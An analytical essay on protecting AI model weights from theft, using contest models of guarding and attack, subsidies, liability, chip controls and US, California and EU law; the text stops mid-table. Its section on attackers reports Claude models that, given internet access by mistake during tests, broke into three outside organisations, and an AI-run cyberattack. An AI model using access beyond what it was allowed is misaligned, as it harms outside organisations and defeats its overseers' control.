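A spy who can reach a model's weights can probably also find out what the model can do. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's progress and can disrupt it. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that such observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Strict security would make it harder still, and a government that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst.

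A developer could let a rival see more without letting it copy the weights. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify locations. Inspectors might be able to confirm, without access to the model, that a company was not running thousands of automated researchers. MIRI objects that states can't easily obtain such inspections by threatening sabotage. A state has to detect a violation before it can punish one, and it would need the inspections to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, which would work only if spies could still get in.

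## The case for governments to pay or compel

The adapted model has only one developer, which may guard too little because it ignores the harm a theft would do to others. When there are several developers, each one's guarding also affects the rest, and they can spend too much as well as too little.

### Too little guarding, or too much

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, distinguishes three benefits of guarding. It reduces how much a thief who gets in can take. A thief who can see the guarding may go to another victim, which Shavell calls diversion. If everyone guards more, theft is less profitable and fewer thieves attempt it, which he calls deterrence.

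An owner acting alone ignores deterrence, since one household's locks hardly affect the burglary rate. Guarding that thieves can't see also doesn't divert them to other houses, so each owner spends less on it than all the owners would choose if they decided together. Owners may spend too much on guarding that thieves can see, because each gains by diverting burglars to a neighbor.

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and a thief will steal whichever is easier to get. A theft costs the victim 20. Each developer can buy a visible defence for 5, which sends the thief to the other developer unless the other has bought it too. With no defences, each has an even chance of being the victim and loses 10 on average. A developer that buys the defence alone pays 5 and is safe, while the other loses 20. So each does better by buying, whatever the other does. Once both have bought, the thief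 again picks one at random, and each loses an average of 15, including the price of the defence, instead of 10.

The result changes if the thief sometimes gives up when both developers are defended. The defences cost 10 in total, so the two developers gain overall only if the defences cut the chance of a theft by more than half. If a theft does harm worth 100 to society as a whole, a cut of more than a tenth is enough to justify the spending. Defences may therefore be worthwhile for society even when they cost AI companies as a group more than they save them.

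Shavell doesn't count stolen goods as a social cost, because they only change hands. By that measure, owners who chose their level of protection together would guard more than is good for society. He notes that people who count stolen property as a loss, and don't care about the thieves' costs, should prefer the level the owners would choose together. That view fits model weights better, but the level is still too low, because the owners would ignore harm to outsiders. An agreement among AI companies could therefore stop them from diverting thieves to one another and still leave the public with too little protection.

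Diversion also affects who gets robbed. Anderson and Bandiera (2005), in *Private enforcement and social efficiency*, find that when rich owners buy protection, predators turn to low-value property. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* points out that shifting crime can benefit society, because the people whom a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions. Pushing a thief from the strongest AI model to a weaker one would probably reduce the harm. But a developer's precautions depend on what the developer itself would lose, and the model that earns the most is not always the most dangerous if stolen.

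Competition discourages AI companies from paying for the strongest security. Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed in 2024 that security level 5 (SL5) would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He called this a "tragedy of the commons" problem, because companies that paid for SL5 would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4.

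Whether a rule would have to be permanent depends on whether thieves turn to an unguarded developer when its rival is guarded. In the next example, guarding costs 5 and prevents theft, but a developer that guards alone also loses 10 in sales to its faster rival. An unguarded developer loses an average of 12 to theft if its rival is also unguarded, and 20 if its rival is guarded.

| | Rival doesn't guard | Rival guards |
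| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer doesn't guard | −12 | −10 |
| Developer guards | −15 | −5 |

Each developer prefers to guard only if its rival does, so it is stable for both to guard or for neither to. Each is 7 better off when both guard than when neither does. A government could therefore require guarding for a few years and then drop the rule, and neither developer would want to stop. But if thieves didn't concentrate on a developer that was unguarded while its rival guarded, so that it lost only 12, the −10 would become −2, and each developer would stop guarding as soon as the rule ended.

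de Meza and Gould (1992), in *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights*, show that an economy can have several stable outcomes of this kind. An outcome may be better than any small change from it and still be worse than a quite different one. They also confirm that owners may enforce their rights either more or less than is efficient, even under perfect competition.

Car theft is an older example of people spending too little on security. Simon Field, a researcher at Britain's Home Office, estimated that car theft cost the United States about $6 billion in 1985, or $45 a year for each car. Over ten years that is $450, so he thought it would pay to build a few hundred dollars' worth of security into every car. Owners had little reason to buy it, because insurance premiums and government spending covered most of the losses. Field concluded that governments should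 set security standards for all cars.

### Why producers might want a ruler

Grossman's *Producers and Predators* (1998) compares guarding that people choose individually with guarding they choose collectively. Grossman's *Make us a king* (2002) works through a simple case in which everyone has the same resources and chooses to be a producer or a predator. The share a producer keeps follows the same formula as in *Inventors and Pirates*.

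Suppose each person has 100 units of resources and θ is 2. If people choose how much to guard, producers spend two thirds of their resources on guarding, as the inventors did, and everyone consumes 11.1 units. If a state makes every producer guard very slightly more than this, predation is no longer worthwhile, so everyone produces and consumes 33.3 units.

Producers can't sustain this outcome by themselves. Once the predators had gone, each producer would do better to stop guarding, and the predators would come back. The state's job in this model is to make producers keep guarding when nobody is stealing. This matters for model weights because a developer that has never had a confirmed theft may find it hard to justify a large security budget.

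When producers decide collectively how much to guard, people consume 1 + θ times as much as when each producer decides alone, which is 1.5 times as much at θ = 0.5 and three times as much at θ = 2. Redistributing resources is no substitute for deciding collectively. Grossman and Kim (2002), in *Predation, Efficiency, and Inequality*, find that if producers choose their own guarding, there are at least θ predators per producer, however resources are divided.

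Grossman's work on inventors used nearly the same equations and reached the opposite conclusion, that there is too much guarding. The conclusions differ because they depend on how easily predators can change occupation. If everyone is equally able, a little more guarding turns all the predators into producers, but if a few geniuses have nearly all the good ideas, the pirates have poor alternatives and only an enormous amount of guarding would stop them. A foreign intelligence agency is more like those pirates, so a small increase in guarding probably wouldn't make it give up.

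Duffy and Kim tested the model experimentally with θ set to 3.4, both with and without a "government", a player who set defence for all the producers. They called the two roles "Type A" and "Type B" so that words like "predator" wouldn't influence the players. With ten players and defence set in steps of ten percentage points, the theory predicted seven predators without a government and none with one.

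| | Predicted without a government | Result | Predicted with a government | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time producers spend on defence | 70% | 56% | 80% | 79% |
| Predators out of ten players | 7 | Slightly above 7 | 0 | 0.6 |

The results are averages over the last ten rounds of three sessions. Most of the shortfall in defence came from one group without a government, whose producers spent only 29% of their time defending. Such failures seemed likely when too few people stayed in the producer role and those who did defended too little.

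Players with a government earned $34.95 each on average, compared with $28.60 for those without. The theory predicted a much larger gap, with earnings of $1.20 a round with a government and about 54 cents without. The players acting as the government took about ten rounds to find the right level, and producers without a government spent less time on defence than predicted and more on making goods. Predators took much of the extra output, but the average includes their earnings, which few people would want to count when the predator is a thief of model weights.

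When a player acting as the government lowered defence from 80% to 70%, between four and eight of the ten other players became predators. A government that requires slightly too little guarding could therefore get very little benefit from the requirement, at least if many thieves are close to giving up.

Nobody in the experiment could disobey the government, but real governments can't count on full compliance. Duffy and Kim suggested a further experiment in which the government would only recommend a level of defence. This would have been a useful test of the voluntary approach the United States has since taken.

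### What a government can change

Ordering companies to spend is only one of the measures a government can take. The next table uses an extended version of the adapted model to show how different measures would affect a developer whose AI model is worth 100. In the example, θ is 0.5, a is 1, and the loss from a theft is 20 for the developer (λ = 0.2) and 100 for society (Λ = 1). The last column excludes the government's cost of running each measure.

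| Measure | What it changes | Spent on guarding | Chance of no theft | Guarding plus average harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 2 | 20% | 82 |
| Subsidy of 80% | Raises h | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Order to spend 50 | Raises h | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Liability for all harm | Raises λ to 1 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Shared intelligence | Halves θ | 4 | 40% | 64 |
| Chip controls | Halve a | 4 | 40% | 64 |
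| Retaliation | Costs the thief 20 | 15.3 | 100% | 15.3 |

If the government pays a share s of the cost of guarding, the developer acts as though its loss from a theft were λ/(1 − s) rather than λ. The right subsidy is 1 − λ/Λ, which is 80% here, so the government pays 40 of the 50 and the developer pays 10. Both sides gain, because the developer's total cost falls from 18 to 10 and other people avoid an average of 64 in harm. A subsidy of 40% would raise the chance of no theft only from 20% to 33%.

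An order to spend 50 gives the same protection, but the developer pays for all of it, so the developer's costs rise from 18 to 50. Shavell recommends subsidies where owners guard too little and taxes where they guard too much. He adds that the state must be able to find out how people use the security they buy.

**Liability.** A developer that had to pay for all the harm from a theft would choose the level of guarding that is best for society without being told what to buy. But it can't pay for a disaster larger than its assets, and it pays nothing for a theft that nobody detects. Liability could also discourage a company from looking hard for signs of a break-in.

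**Shared intelligence.** Information about how attackers work makes each unit of guarding more effective, which lowers θ. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Sending a warning to ten companies costs little more than sending it to one, and because the warning helps them all, it is less likely to push thieves from one company to another.

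The US government has taken some steps in this direction. An executive order of June 2026 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). A bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to work on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Blocking distillation makes weights more attractive to steal, so protection against distillation should come with protection against theft.

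**Chip controls.** Stolen weights are of little use to a thief who can't run them. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that restricts remote access to advanced chips. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also adds licence requirements for such equipment going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

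The rule should lower *a* for a thief who planned to run a stolen model on rented foreign chips. It will do less against a thief who needs only a few copies for a hacking campaign, because running them may not take a "significant" amount of computing power. It will also do little against a state that has enough chips of its own.

Chip controls may even raise a, because they make it harder to train a rival model. The thief in the earlier example values a stolen model at 100 but would pay at most 30 for it, because training an equivalent costs that much. If chip controls halve the value of using the model, to 50, and double the cost of training one, to 60, the thief will pay up to 50. With θ at 0.4, full deterrence would then cost 20 instead of 12. The controls make theft less attractive only if they reduce the value of running a model enough to outweigh the extra cost of training one.

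American chip policy has not moved steadily in one direction either. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensed sales to China. Among other conditions, it caps shipments of each product at half the amount sold for use in the United States and requires the chips' recipients to screen their remote users. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in May 2026 the government confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence even for equipment outside China.

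**Retaliation.** Sanctions, prosecutions and counterattacks raise the cost of stealing. In the adapted model, the most a thief can make is

(√(θan) − √h)²/θ

If θan is 50 and the developer spends 15.3 on guarding, this comes to about 20. A thief who expects to lose 20 through retaliation for trying will therefore stay away. A one-in-five chance of a penalty of 100 is enough to produce that expected loss. The developer will choose to spend the 15.3 because tolerating theft would cost it 18, but it would have to spend 50 to deter the thief by guarding alone.

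The figures that make retaliation look like good value assume that the government can identify the thief and that the thief believes the threat. If the chance of being identified is only one in fifty, the same penalty deters almost nobody. Retaliation against a powerful state could also start a wider conflict, which the table doesn't account for.

A developer can improve its own defences, but it can't control chip exports or impose sanctions on a foreign government, so even people who dislike regulation may want governments to use these tools. They are also more useful in combination, since the threat of retaliation reduces the guarding needed to deter theft, and better detection makes that threat more believable.

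### What the law requires

No general federal law sets how well American AI companies must guard their weights. Mills describes Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, as a voluntary framework. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, but it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

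The US government has used export law instead. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to some model weights and set security requirements for storing advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would not enforce some of the new requirements. In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The department acted because of a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards, not because of a theft.

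One of several proposals before Congress, the American AI Security Act, introduced in September 2026, would require developers to let the NSA evaluate powerful models before release. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reviewing a model before release is different from guarding it, since a developer could pass the NSA's evaluation and still have the weights stolen the following week.

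California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, so they may not have to report a spy who quietly copies the weights. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which would add 0.05% to the losses of a company that already stands to lose $2 billion from a theft.

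Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers to safeguard model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. A draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, so Congress could remove this requirement soon after it takes effect.

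The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers that follow a voluntary code of practice also specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and groups outside government. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, enough to affect λ. But "adequate" is vague, and a company at SL3 could argue that its security already qualifies.

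### Who pays now

There appears to be no published figure for what any government spends on protecting private companies' weights. The American measures described above mostly offer government staff time, through tests, guidance and the clearinghouse, rather than grants for secure buildings or chips, so developers pay for most of the work of protecting their own weights.

In other fields, owners often pay for much of their own protection. Shavell cites estimates from the 1980s that private spending on security against crime was $21.7 billion and public spending was $13.8 billion, about 39% of the total. He thinks it makes sense for owners to provide much of this protection themselves, since nobody would want a state employee to lock each front door.

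But heavy private guarding is expensive. *Predation, Protection and Productivity*, which uses surveys of firms in 142 countries, finds that output falls substantially when firms move workers from production to protection. How the state protects individual firms can greatly affect the total loss.

If Ladish's guess is right that SL5 would take a third of a company's budget, a company with a budget of $9 billion would need to spend $3 billion on it. An 80% subsidy would cost the government $2.4 billion for that one company. Governments may find it easier to pay once for things every developer can use, such as secure chip designs, than to cover a share of each company's security costs.

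### Should governments compel developers?

Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do much more on security and "should frankly be required to do a lot more," according to Mehta. The adapted model supports such a requirement if a theft would do far more harm to others than to the developer, but not for AI models whose theft would hurt only their owners.

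A government with the power to compel might use it for its own ends. The title of Grossman's *Make us a king* comes from the Bible, where the people of Israel ask for a king despite the prophet Samuel's warning that a king would tax them for his own benefit. Grossman asks whether producers are better off with a ruler who cares only about a small elite. The table shows what each producer consumes out of 100 units of resources.

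| θ | No state | State acts for producers | State acts for an elite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 16.7 | 4.2 |

A selfish ruler leaves producers better off than no ruler only when θ is above about 3, where attack is so effective that producers would lose nearly everything without protection. The ruler also has to leave them enough that they don't become predators. At lower values of θ, producers are worse off under a selfish ruler, as Samuel warned. Even a selfish ruler prevents all theft in this model, so good security doesn't show that a government is acting in the public interest.

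The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic shows how much power a government can have over a developer. Its licence requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. Mills reports that the company switched off both models worldwide because it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice. The department lifted the controls 18 days after the letter. Supporters of compulsion can point out that it resolved the problem quickly, but customers who depended on the models would probably have preferred clear rules in advance.

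Regulators may also know too little to set good rules. Shavell notes that owners often know more than the state about where they are vulnerable, and that the state can observe purchases more easily than habits such as locking up. An inspector can confirm that a developer has bought approved hardware, but can't easily tell whether the second employee who approves a request reads it first.

A spending rule can miss the ideal amount and still improve on the developer's own choice. In the example with Λ at 1, guarding and average harm total 82 if the government does nothing. An order to spend 25, half the ideal amount, lowers the total to 54, and an order to spend 75, one and a half times the ideal, lowers it to 75. The bigger risk is that regulators overestimate the harm. If Λ is really 0.4, the total is 34 if the government does nothing, and an order to spend 50 makes society worse off by 16.

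Security requirements could be hardest on smaller companies, because many security measures cost about the same regardless of company size. A programme that costs 50 equals 5% of the value of a model worth 1,000, but half the value of one worth 100. Some small developers would drop out, leaving the market to the largest. Subsidies would help, as would exempting companies whose models are too weak to do much harm, though thieves might then target those companies.

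Deciding which models are weak is difficult. California's law covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If better methods continue to halve, every eight months, the computing power needed for a given performance, a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶ models in two years with an eighth of the computing power. The new model would be as useful to a thief as today's, but it would fall below the threshold.

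## How strong attack is against defence, and what AI does to the balance

In the adapted model, with the thief's gain and society's loss each set at 100, an order to spend 50 on guarding an AI model deters a profit-seeking thief if θ, the effectiveness of attack, is 0.5. If θ is 5, the same order leaves a 68% chance of theft, and society would do better to spend only 5.

People who want SL5 and people who would tolerate theft by states mostly agree that losing the strongest models would be very harmful. They disagree more sharply about whether any affordable defence can keep out a major state. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this implausible, while the SL5 Task Force hopes it is possible and is drafting plans for buildings and chips. The dispute is largely about θ, and each side's recommendation is roughly right if its guess about θ is right.

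### Why θ is hard to measure

Rearranging the contest function gives

θ = (h/g) × (1 − p)/p

so anyone who knew what both sides spent and how often theft succeeded could calculate θ. If a developer spends 100 on guarding, thieves spend 50, and one attempt in three succeeds, θ is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

For model weights, hardly any of this information is public. Intelligence agencies don't publish the budgets of particular operations, and a theft that leaves the original file in place may go unnoticed. It is also unclear which costs to count. Suppose an agency spends 10 on an operation but also uses tools and hidden access that cost 90 to build up over the years. Counting only the 10 makes the estimate of θ ten times too high. Some of a state's advantages have no price, such as the legal power to make a supplier cooperate and keep quiet.

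Attackers can also choose where to attack, and Brundage lists the number of possible routes among their main advantages. Suppose nine separate routes lead to the weights, each with a θ of 0.2. The developer doesn't know which one the thief will use, so it divides its budget evenly. The thief puts everything into one route, which only a ninth of that budget protects. For the system as a whole, θ is therefore 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. At that level even society would not pay for full deterrence, although each defence is strong on its own.

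Past break-ins may make θ look higher than it needs to be for weights. Brundage mentions Chinese hackers who stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. But he points out that intruders typically exploit a software flaw or deceive an employee, which is easier than getting into a deep vault. He thinks weights could be kept in something more like a vault, where equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data.

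### An arms race that changes θ

In Grossman and Kim's model, θ is fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) studies a contest in which attackers use AI to make defences less effective, so the equivalent of θ changes during the contest.

A defender and an attacker each choose how much AI to use, d for the defender and x for the attacker, and pay a cost for each unit. The attacker may also face a fixed cost for adopting AI at all. (Bono writes a for x and h for the function m below, but both letters already have other meanings in the earlier formulas.) The chance of a break-in is

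q = q₀m(x) / [q₀m(x) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(x)ds)]

where q₀ is the chance when neither side uses AI. The function m(x) is the strength of attacks. It starts at 1 and rises with the attacker's AI, whatever the defender does. The function δ(x) is the effectiveness of each unit of the defender's AI, and it falls as the attacker uses AI to get around the defences it meets. Bono calls this fall the adversarial discount. The remaining term, s, measures how much useful information the defender's AI has to work with.

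Bono leaves the functions m and δ general, so these numbers are only illustrative. Let q₀ = 1/2, s = 1, m(x) = √(1 + x) and δ(x) = 1/(1 + x). An attacker that uses 3 units of AI then doubles the strength of its attacks (m(3) = 2) and cuts the effect of each unit of defensive AI to a quarter (δ(3) = 1/4).

| Defender's AI (d) | Chance of a break-in if the attacker uses no AI | Chance if the attacker uses 3 units | Attacker's gain from AI, in percentage points |
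| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 61.5% | 28.2 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 25.0% | 20.5 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 12.9% | 11.0 |

More defensive AI makes a break-in less likely in both columns. But the attacker's gain from AI doubles as defensive AI rises from 0 to 4 units, because the attacker has more defence to wear down. The gain shrinks again only when the defences are strong.

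This can make a small investment in defence backfire. Suppose a break-in is worth 100 to the attacker and the 3 units of AI cost 25. The attacker won't buy them if the defender has no AI, because they would raise the attacker's expected gain by only 16.7. If the defender buys 1 unit, the attacker buys AI too, and the chance of a break-in rises from 50% to 61.5%. If the defender buys 20 units, the attacker doesn't buy AI, and the chance falls to 4.5%.

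Bono thinks this kind of provocation no longer happens, because AI is now so cheap that attackers use it anyway. If the 3 units cost only 5, the attacker would buy them in every row of the table, and more defensive AI would always make the defender safer.

Grossman and Kim's formula contains a milder form of Bono's result. With θ fixed, extra guarding raises the return on further attack spending as long as the attacker has better than even odds. The erosion of defences in Bono's model strengthens this effect and extends it to better-defended targets. If δ stayed at 1 in the example, 4 units of defensive AI would cut the attacker's gain from 16.7 points to 11.9, but with erosion the same 4 units double it.

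The models differ more in how much guarding a defender needs to keep up with attackers. With a fixed θ, each further unit of attack requires the same amount of extra guarding to hold the chance of theft steady. In Bono's model, that amount can rise. Suppose the defender starts with 4 units of guarding and wants to hold the chance of a break-in at 16.7%. When the attacker adds its first 3 units of AI, the defender must buy 32 more units of guarding, or about 11 for each unit of attack. When the attacker adds another 5, the defender must buy another 90, or 18 for each. A developer that measured θ against attackers who had not yet adapted to its defences would therefore be too optimistic.

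In Bono's model, neither side can commit first, whereas the owner can in Grossman and Kim's. If there is only one equilibrium, the arms race ends there wherever it starts, so a defender that invests late suffers more break-ins along the way but eventually becomes as safe as one that invests early. Attackers stop using AI against a capable defender if they wear down defences slowly, but if they wear them down quickly, both sides keep spending heavily.

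Bono also has a partial answer to the problem of many routes. The paper defines an "arms race ratio", R, as how much one more unit of AI helps the attacker divided by how much it helps the defender. In the paper's example, R starts at 0.5, so the first unit of AI helps the defender twice as much as the attacker. R starts at 5 if the defender has to divide its attention among ten systems and nothing it learns about one helps protect the others. If every clue from one system is just as useful for protecting the others, R starts at 0.5 however many systems there are. With ten systems and clues that are half as useful elsewhere, it starts at about 0.9.

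Such monitoring might not be enough against a state that badly wants a particular model. Bono expects an attacker with so much to gain to switch to simpler, less powerful attacks instead of giving up. Theft would still become less likely.

Bono assumes the shapes of m and δ and has no data on how fast attackers wear down real defences, which weakens the argument. The paper makes a good case that θ can change, but not that it will rise.

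### Proofs and patches

A proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind rules out attacks that rely on those flaws, however clever the attacker, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In a project with its partner Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

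AI is well suited to writing proofs because its mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. Nobody has to trust the AI or read the proof, although someone still has to decide what is worth proving.

The guarantees are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors only at 239 entry points that programmers use for testing, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and on a simplified model of one type of computer. A program that never crashes will still send the weights to someone who logs in with a stolen password. If crashes and memory errors were one of the nine routes in the earlier example, closing that route completely would lower θ only from 1.8 to 1.6.

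Proofs would be more useful for a developer that had already isolated its weights. If only a small gateway connects them to the outside, proofs could cover much of the software that a remote thief would have to get past.

For ordinary flaws, AI helps both sides. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples involving Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mozilla used early access to the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from beginning to end.

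Landolt and colleagues argue that giving both sides the same AI doesn't help defenders, because defenders have more to do. Suppose each stage of preparation takes four weeks, and releasing a patch or launching an attack takes one more. The defender has three stages (finding the flaw, writing a patch and testing it), so the patch comes out after 13 weeks. The attacker has two (finding the flaw and preparing to use it), so the attack comes after 9. If AI halves both sides' preparation time, the attack still comes first, after 5 weeks, and the patch comes out after 7. If only the defender has the AI, the patch comes first, after 7 weeks, and the attack comes after 9.

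This is why Landolt and colleagues want developers to give defenders new models before everyone else. Their estimates of AI abilities come from a panel of language models, so their case for giving defenders access first is more convincing than any particular number of weeks. A developer protecting its own systems normally has a head start, since it can use its best model before outsiders can. Losing the weights would end that advantage and give the thief a better tool for the next theft.

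### How far attackers have got

Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic's systems in 2026, under a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers to find flaws. In less than 12 hours, the agents found ways in through other companies' business software. Cathedral's researchers could reach meeting transcripts, salary details and internal chat messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered some of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached source code or model weights.

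Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

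Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells cyber defence and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, head of security at another AI company, read Cathedral's report and thought the problems were real. He thought the risk from outside software was hard for every company to manage, but said Anthropic could have done better.

The episode suggests that θ is high for a developer's business systems. It is much weaker evidence about the weights, because there is no sign that the agents got close to them. It is more worrying for research methods, because the chat messages the researchers reached included discussions of advanced AI models.

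In other incidents, AI has broken into ordinary organisations with little human help. *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) reports that three Claude models had internet access by mistake during security tests, and each got into outside systems in a different way. In November 2025, Anthropic described what it believed was the first large cyberattack to run without much human involvement. The targets included technology companies and government agencies, but the attack succeeded in only a few cases.

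Reports of failures are particularly useful, because a list of successful attacks doesn't show how often attackers fail. Yildirim also describes a hacker who used AI agents against more than 1,200 business websites and reportedly got into more than 100, or about one in twelve. That success rate isn't enough to calculate θ, since nobody knows what the hacker or the site owners spent.

Official statements suggest that better-guarded systems are vulnerable too. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a more cautious account from an unnamed official, who said that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them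 that fast. The difference matters a great deal for θ, because a flaw that other defences make useless adds little to the chance of theft. Intelligence agencies also helped with the test, and a real attacker could not expect that help.

In a letter quoted by the Associated Press, more than 100 security experts called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, attackers can get similar help elsewhere, so the US government can do less to limit AI's effect on θ by restricting access to Mythos, and developers should plan for attackers who have such help.

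The evidence that θ is high is strong for ordinary company networks but weak for isolated weights. Proofs could lower θ, but so far they cover only a small part of what a developer would have to protect.

### Measurements that would help

Staged thefts with known budgets would be the most direct test. Suppose a developer spends 50 on guarding, each team of testers spends 5, and three of ten teams reach the weights. The formula gives θ = (50/5) × 0.3/0.7, or about 4.3. But with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence range runs from about 0.7 to 19. If 30 of 100 attempts succeeded, the range would narrow to 2.7 to 6.7. AI agents could make a hundred attempts affordable, although the developer would learn less from a hundred runs of the same agent than from a hundred different teams.

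The testers should aim for the weights, or a decoy file of the same size, because getting into the email system shows only that the first barrier failed. They should also try again after studying the defences. If they succeed more often the second time with the same budgets, Bono is right that attackers wear defences down, and a single estimate of θ will soon be out of date. If doubling both budgets leaves the success rate unchanged, a fixed θ is a reasonable approximation.

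Developers could also record how long they take to fix a flaw after an AI finds it, and compare this with how long testers take to exploit it. They could also measure the share of past intrusions that proofs would have prevented. None of these tests would fully reproduce a state's spies and legal powers, so the results would probably understate θ for the attackers that developers worry about most.

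The next table shows which recommendation each result would support, assuming the developer loses 20% of the model's value, and the thief's gain and society's loss each equal 100% of it.

| θ | Best policy in the adapted model |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1 | Developers deter theft in their own interest, and governments need not pay or compel |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Full deterrence, with governments paying or compelling |
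| 0.5 to 2 | Guarding worth between an eighth and a half of the model's value, some tolerated theft, and research into designs that lower θ |
| Above 2 | Less guarding, with more effort to limit what a thief can gain or do with the weights |

A rough estimate of θ would be enough to avoid the worst mistakes. If θ is really 0.4 but society believes it is 1, society spends 25 on guarding instead of 40, and the total cost of guarding and theft is only about 6 higher than it had to be. If society believes θ is 4, it spends about 6, and the total is 27 higher. The opposite mistake costs less in this example. If θ is really 4 but society believes it is 0.4, it spends 40, and the total is about 15 higher.

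## Whether attackers can see the defences

The first-mover formulas assume that a thief sees how strong the defences are before deciding whether to attack, and full deterrence depends on this. A thief who can't see the defences has to guess their strength, and an owner who knows this has a reason to spend less.

### When both sides choose at once

Suppose that the owner and the attacker each decide how much to spend without seeing the other's choice. The owner still maximises pn − h and the attacker still maximises a(1 − p)n − g, but neither can influence the other. The owner adds guarding until the last unit saves exactly one unit of property:

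nθg/(h + θg)² = 1

The attacker spends more until the last unit brings in exactly one unit:

anθh/(h + θg)² = 1

Both conditions can hold only if g = ah. If fighting destroys nothing, the two sides therefore spend the same amount. Putting g = ah back into the formulas gives

h = nθa/(1 + θa)²

p = 1/(1 + θa)

With n at 100 and θa at 0.2, the owner spends 20/1.44, or about 14, on guarding and keeps 83% of its property. After subtracting that spending, it has 69 left.

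However small θa is, p stays below 1, so the property is never fully secure. If the attacker were sure to stay away, the owner would stop guarding, and attacking would become worthwhile again. Grossman finds the same share, 1/(1 + θ), in a model where people need both property and effort to produce anything. People in that model fight harder when property matters more to production, but each still keeps the same share. Some attack always occurs in Azuma's more general version too.

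The next table compares the two versions for property worth 100.

| θa | Hidden guarding: spent | Share kept | Left for the owner | Visible guarding: spent | Share kept | Left for the owner |
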